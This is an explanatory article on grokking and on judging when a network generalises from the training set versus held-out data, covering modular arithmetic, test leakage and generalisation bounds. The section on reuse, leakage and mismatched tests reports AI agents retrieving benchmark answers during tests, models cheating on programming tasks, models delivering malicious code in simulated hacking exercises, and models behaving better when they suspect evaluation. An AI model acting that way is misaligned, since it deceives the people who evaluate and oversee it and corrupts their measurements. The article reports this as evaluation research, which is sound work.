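# Detecting from the training set alone when a neural network starts to generalise

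## Memorising, generalising and the sudden change between them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program gives the network an input, compares the output with the correct answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Each such adjustment is one training step, and a run may take thousands or millions of steps. The examples used to adjust the weights form the training set. Researchers usually keep back other examples from the same source and never let them influence the weights. They use these held-out data, which include validation sets and test sets, to measure how well the network performs on examples outside the training set.

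A network generalises when it answers new cases correctly. It memorises when it fits its training examples one by one, in a way that does not carry over to new cases. In most practical training, accuracy on the training set and accuracy on held-out data rise more or less together. In some experiments, however, the network fits its training set perfectly but does badly on held-out data for a long time, then starts to get nearly everything right within a short stretch of training. This late generalisation is called grokking. Anyone with held-out data can observe it, but it is much less clear whether anyone could detect it from the weights and the training examples alone.

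### Addition modulo 97

The standard test case is addition modulo 97, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97, so that 50 + 60 gives 13. Both inputs run from 0 to 96, so there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs, each with one of 97 answers. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) trains by default on a random 30% of the pairs, about 2,820, and holds out the remaining 6,590 or so.

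Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) started this line of research with *Grokking*. They gave each number its own abstract symbol, so the network receives no hint that its inputs are numbers, and at the outset 50 is no closer to 51 than to 3. The network has to fill the gaps in a table of symbols, which they compare to solving a Sudoku.

A network can fit the 2,820 training sums either by storing them like a lookup table or by computing the sum. Both solutions score 100% on the training set. On the held-out pairs, a pure lookup table scores about 1%, no better than chance, because storing the answer to 50 + 60 doesn't help with 51 + 60. A network that computes the sum scores 100% on those pairs too. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this experiment is clean because the held-out pairs are missing entries of the same finite table, so a network's failure on them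 cannot be due to the test differing in kind from the training.

### What grokking looks like

Power and colleagues' best-known curves come from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 400,000 weights, trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy changed very little until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Held-out loss, a finer measure of error that also reflects how much probability the network puts on wrong answers, grew worse from about step 100 to step 100,000 and only then improved. A practitioner following the usual advice to stop when held-out loss rises would have ended the run long before the network generalised.

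Power and colleagues switched off weight decay in that run to show how late generalisation can begin. Weight decay is a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights and so favours solutions with small weights. With it on, the wait is far shorter. Golwala's network for addition modulo 97 passed 95% held-out accuracy at step 4,400. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a somewhat larger transformer passed 90% on the same task at about step 2,900. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces the delay on this task with half the pairs in the training set.

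The effect depends on several settings. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found it only within a narrow range of weight decay, with both too much and too little preventing generalisation. The amount of data matters at least as much. On a related table, which combines reorderings of five objects, Power and colleagues found that with 25 to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing one further percentage point lengthened the median wait for generalisation by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the delay shrank and the two accuracy curves tended to move together. On some tables, the network did not generalise within the training budget. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, this was true even with 95% of the entries in the training set.

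A network can stay partway between memorising and generalising. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026), five networks trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay never grokked but ended at about 31% held-out accuracy, where guessing would give less than 1%. All five networks with weight decay reached 100%. In the six-operation comparison in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, runs that never grokked reached up to 78%.

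To date the change, then, one needs a cut-off. The onset of generalisation is the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in training) at which held-out accuracy passes a stated threshold. Zhao defines the grokking delay as a ratio,

$$\text{delay} = \frac{t_{\text{test}}}{t_{\text{train}}},$$

where the two times are the first steps at which held-out and training accuracy reach the same threshold. For the division run of 2022 the ratio is near 1,000. Zhao also warns that moving the threshold from 95% to 99% can change the delay, and this is a real problem in practice. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, settled on 98% for held-out accuracy because some of their runs hovered just above that level for many passes through the data, and they did not want to count those runs as grokking.

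### Two senses of "phase transition"

Much of the literature calls the jump a phase transition, by analogy with the freezing of water. Used loosely, the term means only that a curve is steep. A steep curve is weak evidence of a phase transition in a stricter sense, partly because accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. If the probability that a network gives to the correct answer rises gradually from 1% to 60%, its accuracy on that question stays at zero until the correct answer becomes the most probable one, then jumps to 100%. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the sudden appearance of abilities in large language models is partly an artefact of this kind.

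Physicists use "phase transition" more strictly, to mean a change in the behaviour of a whole system that becomes sharper as the system grows and is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinite size. A single network on a single task has only one size, so no curve from it can show whether a change meets this definition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out to test this with the methods that physicists apply to finite samples.

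Such tests need a size to vary and an order parameter, which is a number that is low in one regime and high in the other. For size Bi and colleagues took the modulus p, and kept the network and the training procedure fixed. Their order parameter comes from the network's internal activity on held-out pairs. They measured how this activity varies from pair to pair, sorted the directions of variation from largest to smallest, and compared the share of the top five with that of all the rest:

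$$m = \log\frac{s_1+\dots+s_5}{s_6+\dots+s_d}$$

Here $s_j$ is the share of the variation that lies along direction j, out of d directions. The value of m is low when the representation is scattered and high when a few patterns dominate it. They then varied the fraction f of the table in the training set, first over 13 primes from 53 to 251 and then on a finer grid with primes up to 397. They ran every setting 50 times, each time from different random starting weights.

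If the change is a transition in the strict sense, m should rise more steeply with f as p grows, and it did. A further statistic, computed across the 50 runs,

$$U = 1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

should give curves that cross at the same f whatever the size. They crossed near f = 0.39 on the coarse grid and near 0.42 on the fine one. Finally, the spread between runs at its peak should keep growing with p, where a merely smooth change would make it level off. Continued growth fitted better, by 11.4 points on the coarse grid and 16.8 on the fine one under the Akaike criterion, a standard score for comparing fitted curves on which a gap of ten already counts as large. Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is abrupt, like freezing, or continuous. At the two largest primes U turned negative, which hints at an abrupt one, but the runs did not split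 into two clumps as they should have done in that case.

This is the most careful support for the phase-transition language, but the quantity that crosses a boundary is f, the share of the table in the training set. It is not time, since m is averaged over the last 40 logged checkpoints of each run. Bi and colleagues have located a boundary between amounts of data that leave a network disorganised and amounts that leave it organised, but they have not shown that a single network crosses a phase boundary during training. The value of the boundary also seems to depend as much on the training recipe as on the arithmetic, since Golwala's network generalised with f = 0.30 (although the boundary is still blurred at a modulus as small as 97). "Generalisation transition" is a safer name for the stretch of training in which held-out performance rises from poor to good, because it does not imply that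 the change is a phase transition.

### How common is grokking?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, class grokking among the curiosities of the field and describe it as "not being a practical concern in training frontier models". They note that it typically appears on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows, and that attempts to find the standard form in realistic settings have failed. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by starting training with greatly enlarged weights. *Omnigrok* (2022), the main example, reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but in a non-standard set-up and in a less dramatic form.

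The boldest statement of the opposite view is a paper title, *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024). The paper reports that many ordinary image classifiers, trained from ordinary starting weights, showed a late jump in accuracy on adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to mislead the network. Accuracy on normal held-out images had risen long before, so although the delayed robustness is a real finding, calling it grokking stretches the term. The effect also disappeared with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals.

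In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) attribute grokking to a mismatch between the training and test data, which gives a reason to expect delayed generalisation outside arithmetic. In one experiment they divided each class of a synthetic dataset into subclasses and removed some examples of certain subclasses from the training set only. The network then generalised late, even with dense data and little tuning, and it did not generalise at all when they removed a subclass entirely. Real data often has similarly uneven coverage, so the same delay may occur there. However, Carvalho and colleagues created the imbalance deliberately, including in their experiments on handwritten digits, so they have shown that it can lead to grokking but not how often it does.

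Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from Song and Ye's experiments on modular arithmetic itself. They timed how long transformers of many sizes take to learn division modulo p and to memorise the same number of random answers. Small networks learned the rule before they could have memorised the table, so they generalised with no delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise it. By extrapolating the two timings, they predicted that no size of network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in every one of its ten runs.

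The sceptics seem to be right that the textbook curve, with its long flat stretch and late jump on ordinary test data, is rare outside small tables. It seems more common for a model to learn a particular skill late. In language models, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports delays that differ between groups of training data, and *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) reports delays for five points of English grammar. The dispute affects how useful any substitute for held-out data would be. Training accuracy gives a fair idea of when the model generalises if test accuracy rises with it, but no idea if the two separate. Training accuracy alone can't show which is happening.

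### How much outside information a measure uses

The 2026 paper *Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* tracks how similar a model's circuits (the parts of its computation responsible for a behaviour) are across the subtasks of a task. Its abstract concludes that generalisation phase transitions "can be measured directly on the training set". There are similar claims for many other measures, which differ considerably in what they require besides the network.

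| Information used | In the modulo-97 example | A measure of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The saved weights | Total size of the weights, a baseline in Golwala |
| Weights and training examples | Also the 2,820 training sums with their answers | Similarity of the internal routes that training examples take, in Li and colleagues |
| Weights, training examples and the correct rule | Also the knowledge that the answers are sums modulo 97 | Match with the wave patterns suited to modular addition, discussed by Zhao |
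| Held-out inputs without labels | Also held-out pairs, but not their answers | The order parameter of Bi and colleagues |
| Held-out inputs with labels | Also the answers to those pairs | Held-out accuracy; the distance ratio of Golwala |

Strictly, a training-set measure uses only the weights, or the weights and the training examples. The spectral exponent in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) qualifies because it describes the distribution of values within the weight matrices and needs no data.

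Some measures use no held-out examples but rely on knowing the correct rule. A researcher who knows that the task is addition modulo 97 can write down all the missing answers and test the network on them directly. These measures are valuable for understanding what happens inside a network during the long delay between memorising and generalising, but they cannot replace held-out data on a task whose rule nobody knows.

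Held-out inputs without labels are often easy to get, because the main expense is usually the labels rather than the photographs or sentences themselves. Golwala's ratio needs the labels too, because it compares the distance between the centres of the answer classes, inside the network, with the scatter within each class. Golwala counts the use of held-out data as an advantage, since memorisation cannot inflate the score. That is reasonable, but it makes comparing the ratio with the size of the weights uneven, since measuring the weights requires no held-out data. Some measures need held-out data only when applied in certain ways. Humayun and colleagues, for example, count how many of a network's internal boundaries pass close to a given point, and they do this around training, test and random points.

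Any measure in the table may depend indirectly on held-out accuracy if someone used that accuracy to tune its alarm threshold. Golwala's weight-size alarm goes off when the size of the weights drops below 75% of its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose the thresholds in a preliminary sweep on one run and then kept them fixed. But judging thresholds in such a sweep requires knowing when the run generalised, which is determined from held-out accuracy. So although the measure itself needs only the weights, choosing its threshold required held-out labels, and anyone who uses the alarm on a new task without held-out data must trust that 75% is still right.

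Testing the warning signal on new runs helps, but checking the result again requires held-out data. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) includes such a test on 17 new runs, 12 of which never grokked. The signal still rose in one of those 12, and held-out accuracy was needed to establish that the network had not generalised.

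## Why generalisation is normally measured on held-out data

Accuracy on the training set is a biased guide to accuracy on new examples, because training picks the weights that make it high. An exercise in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows how large the bias can get. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even day. There are 2n students, and the learning program is trained on n of them, drawn at random. It may pick any rule that assigns "odd" or "even" to each ID number. Some rule always fits the sample perfectly, so the training error is zero. But ID numbers carry no information about birthdays, so the rule is right only half the time for students outside the sample. Those students make up at least half of the total, so the expected error over all students is at least a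 quarter.

The training error really is zero, but it is misleading because the choice of list depended on the sample. With other students in the sample, the program would have picked another list. It also matters how many lists the program could choose from. If there had been only two, both written before anyone looked at the students, the chance that either would fit all 20 by luck would be about two in a million, so a perfect training score would be strong evidence of generalisation. Similarly, one traditional explanation of why neural networks generalise is that, despite their many weights, they can in effect choose from only a limited range of rules.

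### Networks trained on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put that explanation to the test. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. They then trained standard image networks on it with the same settings as before. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out the logic, a network with a limited range of rules should have failed to fit such labels, and its ignorance would have shown up as high training error. These are the results without weight decay or similar aids:

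| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 10.48% |
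| Inception v3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that generalised to the test data. Three networks trained on true labels all reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, so training accuracy could not rank them, even though their test accuracies ranged from 52% to 86%.

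Zhang and colleagues also randomised only part of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly however many labels were random, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as that share grew. Even with two of the usual restraints on memorisation, weight decay and dropout (which disables random parts of the network during training), the ImageNet network fitted 91% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network can fit any labels on n examples with only 2n + d weights, where d is the count of numbers in each input. For 2,820 training sums with two inputs each, that is 5,642 weights, whereas the transformer in the original grokking experiments had about 400,000.

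The experiment rules out training accuracy as a sign of generalisation, but not every other quantity computed from the training set. Training on random labels took longer than training on the true labels by a small constant factor, and the slowdown, which can be measured without any test images, grew with the share of corrupted labels.

The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about the size of the weights, perhaps the most obvious candidate. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a linear method that finds the smallest possible weights. When they first passed the images through a wavelet filter, the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, yet test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. This is evidence against treating a low value as good in itself, but not against following the size of the weights within a single run, because the filter changes the inputs.

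### Why a fresh sample works

Held-out examples avoid the bias because the network's weights do not depend on them. If a network's true accuracy is a, it answers each randomly drawn held-out example correctly with probability a, like a biased coin landing heads. Measuring accuracy is then the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from n flips. Hoeffding's inequality, proved in 1963, limits how far the measured accuracy â is likely to fall from the true one:

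$$P\left(|\hat{a}-a|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

With n = 1,000, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many examples, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400. The formula does not depend on the number of weights, the design of the network or the length of training, so it holds equally for a lookup table and for a network that computes the sum.

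Detecting a change as large as grokking takes far fewer held-out examples. Twenty sums give a margin of error of 30 percentage points, which is ample for telling 1% accuracy from 100%. Keeping that margin at 1,000 checkpoints simultaneously takes about 60. This weakens one common argument for training-set measures, that they save data. On a task like addition modulo 97, they would save about 60 of the 9,409 pairs.

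Determining exactly when generalisation starts is harder. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a measured accuracy of 98% on 1,000 examples is compatible with a true accuracy below 94%. But the inequality is loose near 0% and 100%, and the textbook derives a tighter one. The normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.9 percentage points at 98%, which is small enough to distinguish a threshold of 95% from one of 98%, but barely small enough to distinguish 98% from 99%.

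In modular arithmetic, a researcher who tests a random sample of the held-out pairs draws each pair at most once, and Hoeffding's bound still applies to samples drawn this way. Testing all 6,590 held-out pairs eliminates sampling error, so the accuracy curves in grokking experiments can be exact, unlike those for photographs or text.

The argument holds only if the held-out examples had no influence on the network, including on its selection, and come from the same source as the cases on which the network will be used. Most complaints about test sets are that one of these conditions was not met.

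### Reuse and leakage

Data that has been used to choose a model no longer gives an unbiased score for that model, even if it is still called a test set. The textbook gives the example of a researcher who scores one method on the test set, is disappointed, trains a neural network instead, and adopts it because it scores better on the same test set.

For a list of M candidates fixed in advance, the cost of choosing is modest. The chance that at least one of the M scores misleads is at most M times the chance for a single score, so the margin becomes

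$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40M)}{2n}}$$

The same test set can be used to evaluate every checkpoint of a run, provided that nobody used it to steer the run, but the margin of error must be wider to cover all the checkpoints at once. With 1,000 test examples, the margin grows from 4.3 percentage points for one checkpoint to 7.3 for 1,000 checkpoints.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet without regularisation. It finished at 59.80% test accuracy, but its best checkpoint had reached 63.16%. They called the difference only a potential gain from stopping early, because a rigorous claim would need another test set that had not been used to choose the checkpoint. They were right to be careful, but with 50,000 validation images, the margin of error is about one point for each score, even with 1,000 checkpoints to choose from. Chance could therefore explain at most about two of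 the 3.4 points.

The formula gives a much weaker guarantee when people design each new model based on earlier scores. The candidates are then no longer fixed in advance, so M would have to count every model that people might have built if the scores had been different. Popular public benchmarks are normally used this way.

Leakage is a more direct failure. If a tenth of the held-out sums modulo 97 were also in the training set, a lookup table would score about 11% on the test instead of 1%. Near-copies can have a larger effect. For example, 50 + 60 and 60 + 50 are separate entries in the table but have the same answer. With 30% of the table in the training set, a network that stored its training sums and ignored the order of the two numbers would get about 30% of the held-out pairs right without being able to add. That score would accurately measure its performance on the missing entries,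 but it would be easy to mistake for partial progress in learning to add.

Systems that can act on a computer can look up the answers during a test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its experimental agents had exploited weaknesses in their testing environment and, as The Indian Express reported, retrieved benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. A score obtained this way does not measure generalisation, however carefully the developers kept the test items out of training. A measure computed from the weights and the training examples would prevent this kind of cheating, because there would be no test answers to find.

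### What holding data back costs

A network cannot learn from the labelled examples in its test set. Holding them out usually does little harm, but it can severely delay generalisation when the training data is near the minimum needed for grokking. On the table of reorderings of five objects, removing one percentage point of the training data, or 144 entries, made the network take nearly 50% longer to generalise. A researcher who had answers for only 30% of that table could hold out 144 of them and see the jump in test accuracy clearly, but would have to train the network for longer to reach it.

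Labels can also be expensive, for instance when each one requires a doctor's diagnosis or a laboratory test. While 60 examples are enough to detect one big jump, following a hundred separate skills would take 6,000. When no labels can be spared for a held-out set, even deciding when to stop training requires some substitute for held-out loss.

Cross-validation is the traditional remedy for scarce data. The researcher divides the examples into, say, ten parts, trains ten networks, each without one of the parts, and tests each network on the part left out. The textbook calls the standard procedure a heuristic without theoretical guarantees, though fairly robust in practice. A more basic drawback for detecting when a network starts to generalise is that cross-validation measures ten other networks, and networks that start from different random weights may generalise at different times. The researcher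 therefore cannot tell from their average onset whether the original network has started to generalise.

### Tests unlike the conditions of use

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to new examples from the same source as the test examples. The textbook's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter. A held-out sample of newspaper articles would give a precise estimate of the model's performance on the newspaper, but not on Twitter. A training-set measure has the same limitation, because the training examples also come from the newspaper.

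Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured a gap of this kind at OpenAI by comparing how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test checked whether a model working as an agent respects warnings it comes across. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so the sizes of the gaps may be inexact.

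Part of the gap seems to come from what the models infer about the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their written reasoning identified the purpose correctly, but in 22.8% when it mistook the task for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions.

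A model can also score better on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), released in October by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, shows this difficulty. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded whether they attacked outsiders. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, two newer Anthropic models.

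Despite the large apparent improvement, Järviniemi and colleagues could not say with confidence whether the newer Anthropic models behaved better or were only better at spotting the test. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so far more often.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) examined how knowing about a test affects another Anthropic model, Fable 5.2. When peralice added one line to a programming task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

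More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) presents a simulated setting whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. That study dates from April, however, and the report on Mythos 5 describes signs that newer OpenAI models suspect they are in a simulation more often than older ones do.

All this concerns the behaviour of capable language models. A small transformer that maps pairs of symbols to a third symbol cannot distinguish a test sum from any other, so test recognition is no reason to distrust the accuracy curves in grokking experiments.

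### Training in a single pass

When each batch contains only examples the network has not yet trained on, as is common, training produces a held-out measurement with no extra computation. Each step computes the loss on the batch before adjusting the weights, so the loss measures how well the network does on new data. Using this loss to measure generalisation is called progressive validation. *OEUVRE* (2025) calls it the prequential method, and *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) analyses a version called rolling validation, which scores the model fitted to the first i examples on example i + 1.

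The same training loss therefore means different things in different runs. Developers have typically trained large language models on most of their text only once or a few times. During a single pass, a falling loss is direct evidence that the model is getting better at predicting unseen text of the same kind, but after many passes it may reflect only memorisation.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which the networks began to fit only after several passes through the training set. In the first pass, no network could have predicted the labels better than chance, because each was drawn at random, so the loss recorded before each update accurately measured generalisation. From the second pass on, it no longer did, because the networks had already trained on those labels.

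Grokking experiments, by contrast, repeat their training data many times. With batches of 512, one pass through 2,820 sums takes six steps, so a network that generalises at step 4,400 has by then trained on every sum more than 700 times. When a small training set is repeated this often, the recorded loss is uninformative about generalisation, and a training-set measure would be useful. Even a nominally single pass can include some repetition, since a document may appear twice in the collection.

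Progressive validation is harder to interpret than an ordinary test because the network changes after each batch. Hoeffding's inequality applies to one batch at a time. An extension of it covers the average over many batches, but that average estimates the mean performance of all the networks produced during training, most of them older than the current one. *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021) notes that validation loss can be lower than the training loss for the same pass, because the program computes the validation loss at the end, with the improved weights.

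The lag matters when dating a transition. If accuracy jumped from 0% to 100% in a single step, an average over the last 1,000 steps would not reach 95% until 950 steps later. A shorter window reduces the lag but makes the curve noisier. To avoid this trade-off, *OEUVRE* proposes scoring each new example with both the current model and the previous one, and using both scores to update the running estimate. An easy or hard example affects both scores alike, so the difference between them mostly reflects the latest change in the model.

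Even a perfect estimate of this loss is only an average over the training text, so a skill that rarely comes up there hardly affects it. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model goes from guessing among ten digits to always being right. Its loss on those words falls from 2.3 to zero, but the overall loss falls by only 0.000023, too little to notice on a training curve. Developers can track the loss on sums separately if they can pick them out of the training text. For a task that the text does not contain, such as a long job with software tools in which the model must decide whether to heed a warning, they still need a purpose-built test.

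## Theory: what the training data can and cannot determine

A lookup table and the rule of addition give the same answers to the training sums modulo 97, so no score based only on those answers can distinguish them. A measure that does must also use the network's internals or an assumption about how training produced the network.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same network can fit the training data with weights that label the test data correctly or with weights that label it wrongly. In some situations, the training set alone is still enough to estimate performance on new cases. All such estimates rest on assumptions, so whether they work for grokking depends on whether those assumptions hold there.

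### New labels for the same inputs

The simplest of these situations is linear regression. Suppose there are n fixed inputs, and each label is a true value plus random noise. A method fits the labels $y_i$ and returns predictions $\hat y_i$. Fresh noise then produces a second set of labels for the same inputs. The optimism formula of the statistician Bradley Efron gives the expected difference between the mean squared errors on the two sets of labels:

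$$\mathbb{E}[\text{fresh error}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{training error}]=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i)$$

Expanding the squares shows that the expected training error and the expected error on fresh labels differ only in the term containing the product of label and prediction. The training labels are correlated with the predictions because they helped to shape them, while the fresh labels had no influence on the predictions. The covariance therefore measures how closely each prediction follows its own label, and corrections of this kind are called covariance penalties.

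For ordinary least squares with p parameters and noise of variance σ², the covariances add up to pσ². With 100 examples, 10 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the gap is 2 × 10 / 100 = 0.2. If the true relation is linear, the expected training error is 0.9, because the fit absorbs a tenth of the noise, and the expected error on fresh labels is 1.1. A researcher who knows the noise variance can get an unbiased estimate of the expected error on fresh labels by adding 0.2 to the training error, without any held-out data.

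A neural network has no such simple expression for the covariances, but one can estimate them by altering the labels slightly, retraining, and measuring how far the predictions move. A larger problem is that the formula covers only new labels for the training inputs. Sums modulo 97 have no noise, so the new label for 50 + 60 is 13 again, and a lookup table gets it right. The formula correctly gives the lookup table an optimism of zero, but this does not measure its error on pairs missing from the training set.

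### Averaging over many networks

Sumio Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, or WAIC, does aim at new inputs. It requires a posterior, which is a probability distribution over weights that combines a prior belief with the fit to the training data. Writing $\mathbb{E}_w$ and $\mathrm{Var}_w$ for the mean and variance over that distribution,

$$\text{WAIC}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \mathbb{E}_w\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_w\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big]$$

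The first term is the training loss of the averaged prediction. The second is a penalty that grows as the probabilities assigned to the training answers vary more across plausible weight settings. In the regression example, the variances add up to about 10, the number of parameters, so the penalty is about 0.1. This matches Efron's 0.2 because, with unit noise, this loss is half the squared error plus a constant.

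Older criteria, such as Akaike's, count parameters and assume that the data single out one best setting of them. Neural networks violate this assumption because many different weights compute the same function. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) does not require a single best setting. Watanabe's *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) shows that, with enough data, WAIC agrees with the score from leaving out each example in turn and predicting it from the others.

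The result assumes independent examples from one source and a sample that is large for the model. It also concerns an average over the posterior, whereas training produces a single network. A grokking run with 2,820 examples and some 400,000 weights fits these conditions poorly. If every weight setting in the average gives every training answer a probability close to one, the variances and the penalty are close to zero, whether those settings implement memorisation or addition. Watanabe's theory has had more influence on the study of grokking through a related quantity, the local learning coefficient, which describes the region of weight space around a single trained network.

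### Stability of the training procedure

Another approach starts from the training procedure. A procedure is β-stable if swapping one training example for another never changes the resulting network's loss on any example by more than β. The expected gap between training loss and loss on new examples is then at most β.

The proof replaces one training example with a new one from the same source and retrains the network. Because the two examples are interchangeable, the original network's expected loss on the new example equals the retrained network's expected loss on the example that was removed. The gap is therefore the average change in the loss on a training example when another replaces it in the training set, and β limits that change.

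Removing 50 + 60 from the training set changes a lookup table's output for that sum about as much as possible, because the table no longer has an answer. The removal doesn't change the output of a procedure that reliably finds the rule. Stability therefore distinguishes the two, as it should. But measuring it directly means retraining without an example and then testing on that example, which is cross-validation.

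Avoiding this requires a proof that the training procedure is stable. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives one for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. For suitably smooth losses, the stability constant β shrinks as the number of examples grows, but rises with every training step. Grokking networks generalise only after long training, so the bound loosens as training brings them closer to generalising.

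### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

Compression bounds need no assumption about the training procedure. They extend the earlier argument about choosing among M candidates, where the margin of error grew with the logarithm of M. If the list of candidates is fixed before anyone sees the data, the researcher can divide the permitted risk of being misled unequally among them. A natural rule gives a network with a description of L bits a share proportional to $2^{-L}$. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network on the list then satisfies

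$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound gives very different results for a lookup table and a rule. Storing 2,820 answers, each one of 97 possible values, takes about 18,600 bits. At 95% confidence, the square root is then 1.5, which makes the bound vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. If the network's behaviour instead has a 100-bit description in a language chosen beforehand, the square root is 0.11, so the network gets at least 89% of the whole table right. Even if every error falls in the 70% of the table that was held out, at least 84% of the held-out pairs are right. The only assumption is that the training pairs are a random sample of the table.

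The short description is hard to find. It gives a guarantee on this task only if it is under about 8,100 bits, or a fiftieth of a bit for each of the 400,000 weights. No program can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object, so in practice L is the length of the shortest description the best available compressor can find. If that description is too long, the network may have memorised its data, or the compressor may have missed the rule.

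PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one network to a probability distribution over networks, and the penalty becomes the divergence of that distribution from one fixed in advance. If the training error barely changes when random noise disturbs the weights, a wide distribution fits the training data nearly as well, and the penalty is small. This connects the bounds to sharpness, which measures how quickly the training error rises as the weights move. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that only the chosen network's prior probability and training performance matter, however the developer selected the network. The compression bound above holds for all networks on the list at once, so it also covers every checkpoint of a run with no further correction.

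### Bounds for language models

In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first generalisation bounds for large language models that were better than random guessing, for models with up to about 800 million weights. They counted each document as one example because the words within a document are not independent. There are far fewer documents than weights, so they had to restrict training to a small set of adjustable numbers, and the resulting compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

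Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, the words and word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. Their dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, so a model with 70 billion weights stored at two bits each takes up only about 0.12 bits per token. They obtained bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a model in practical use, without changing its training.

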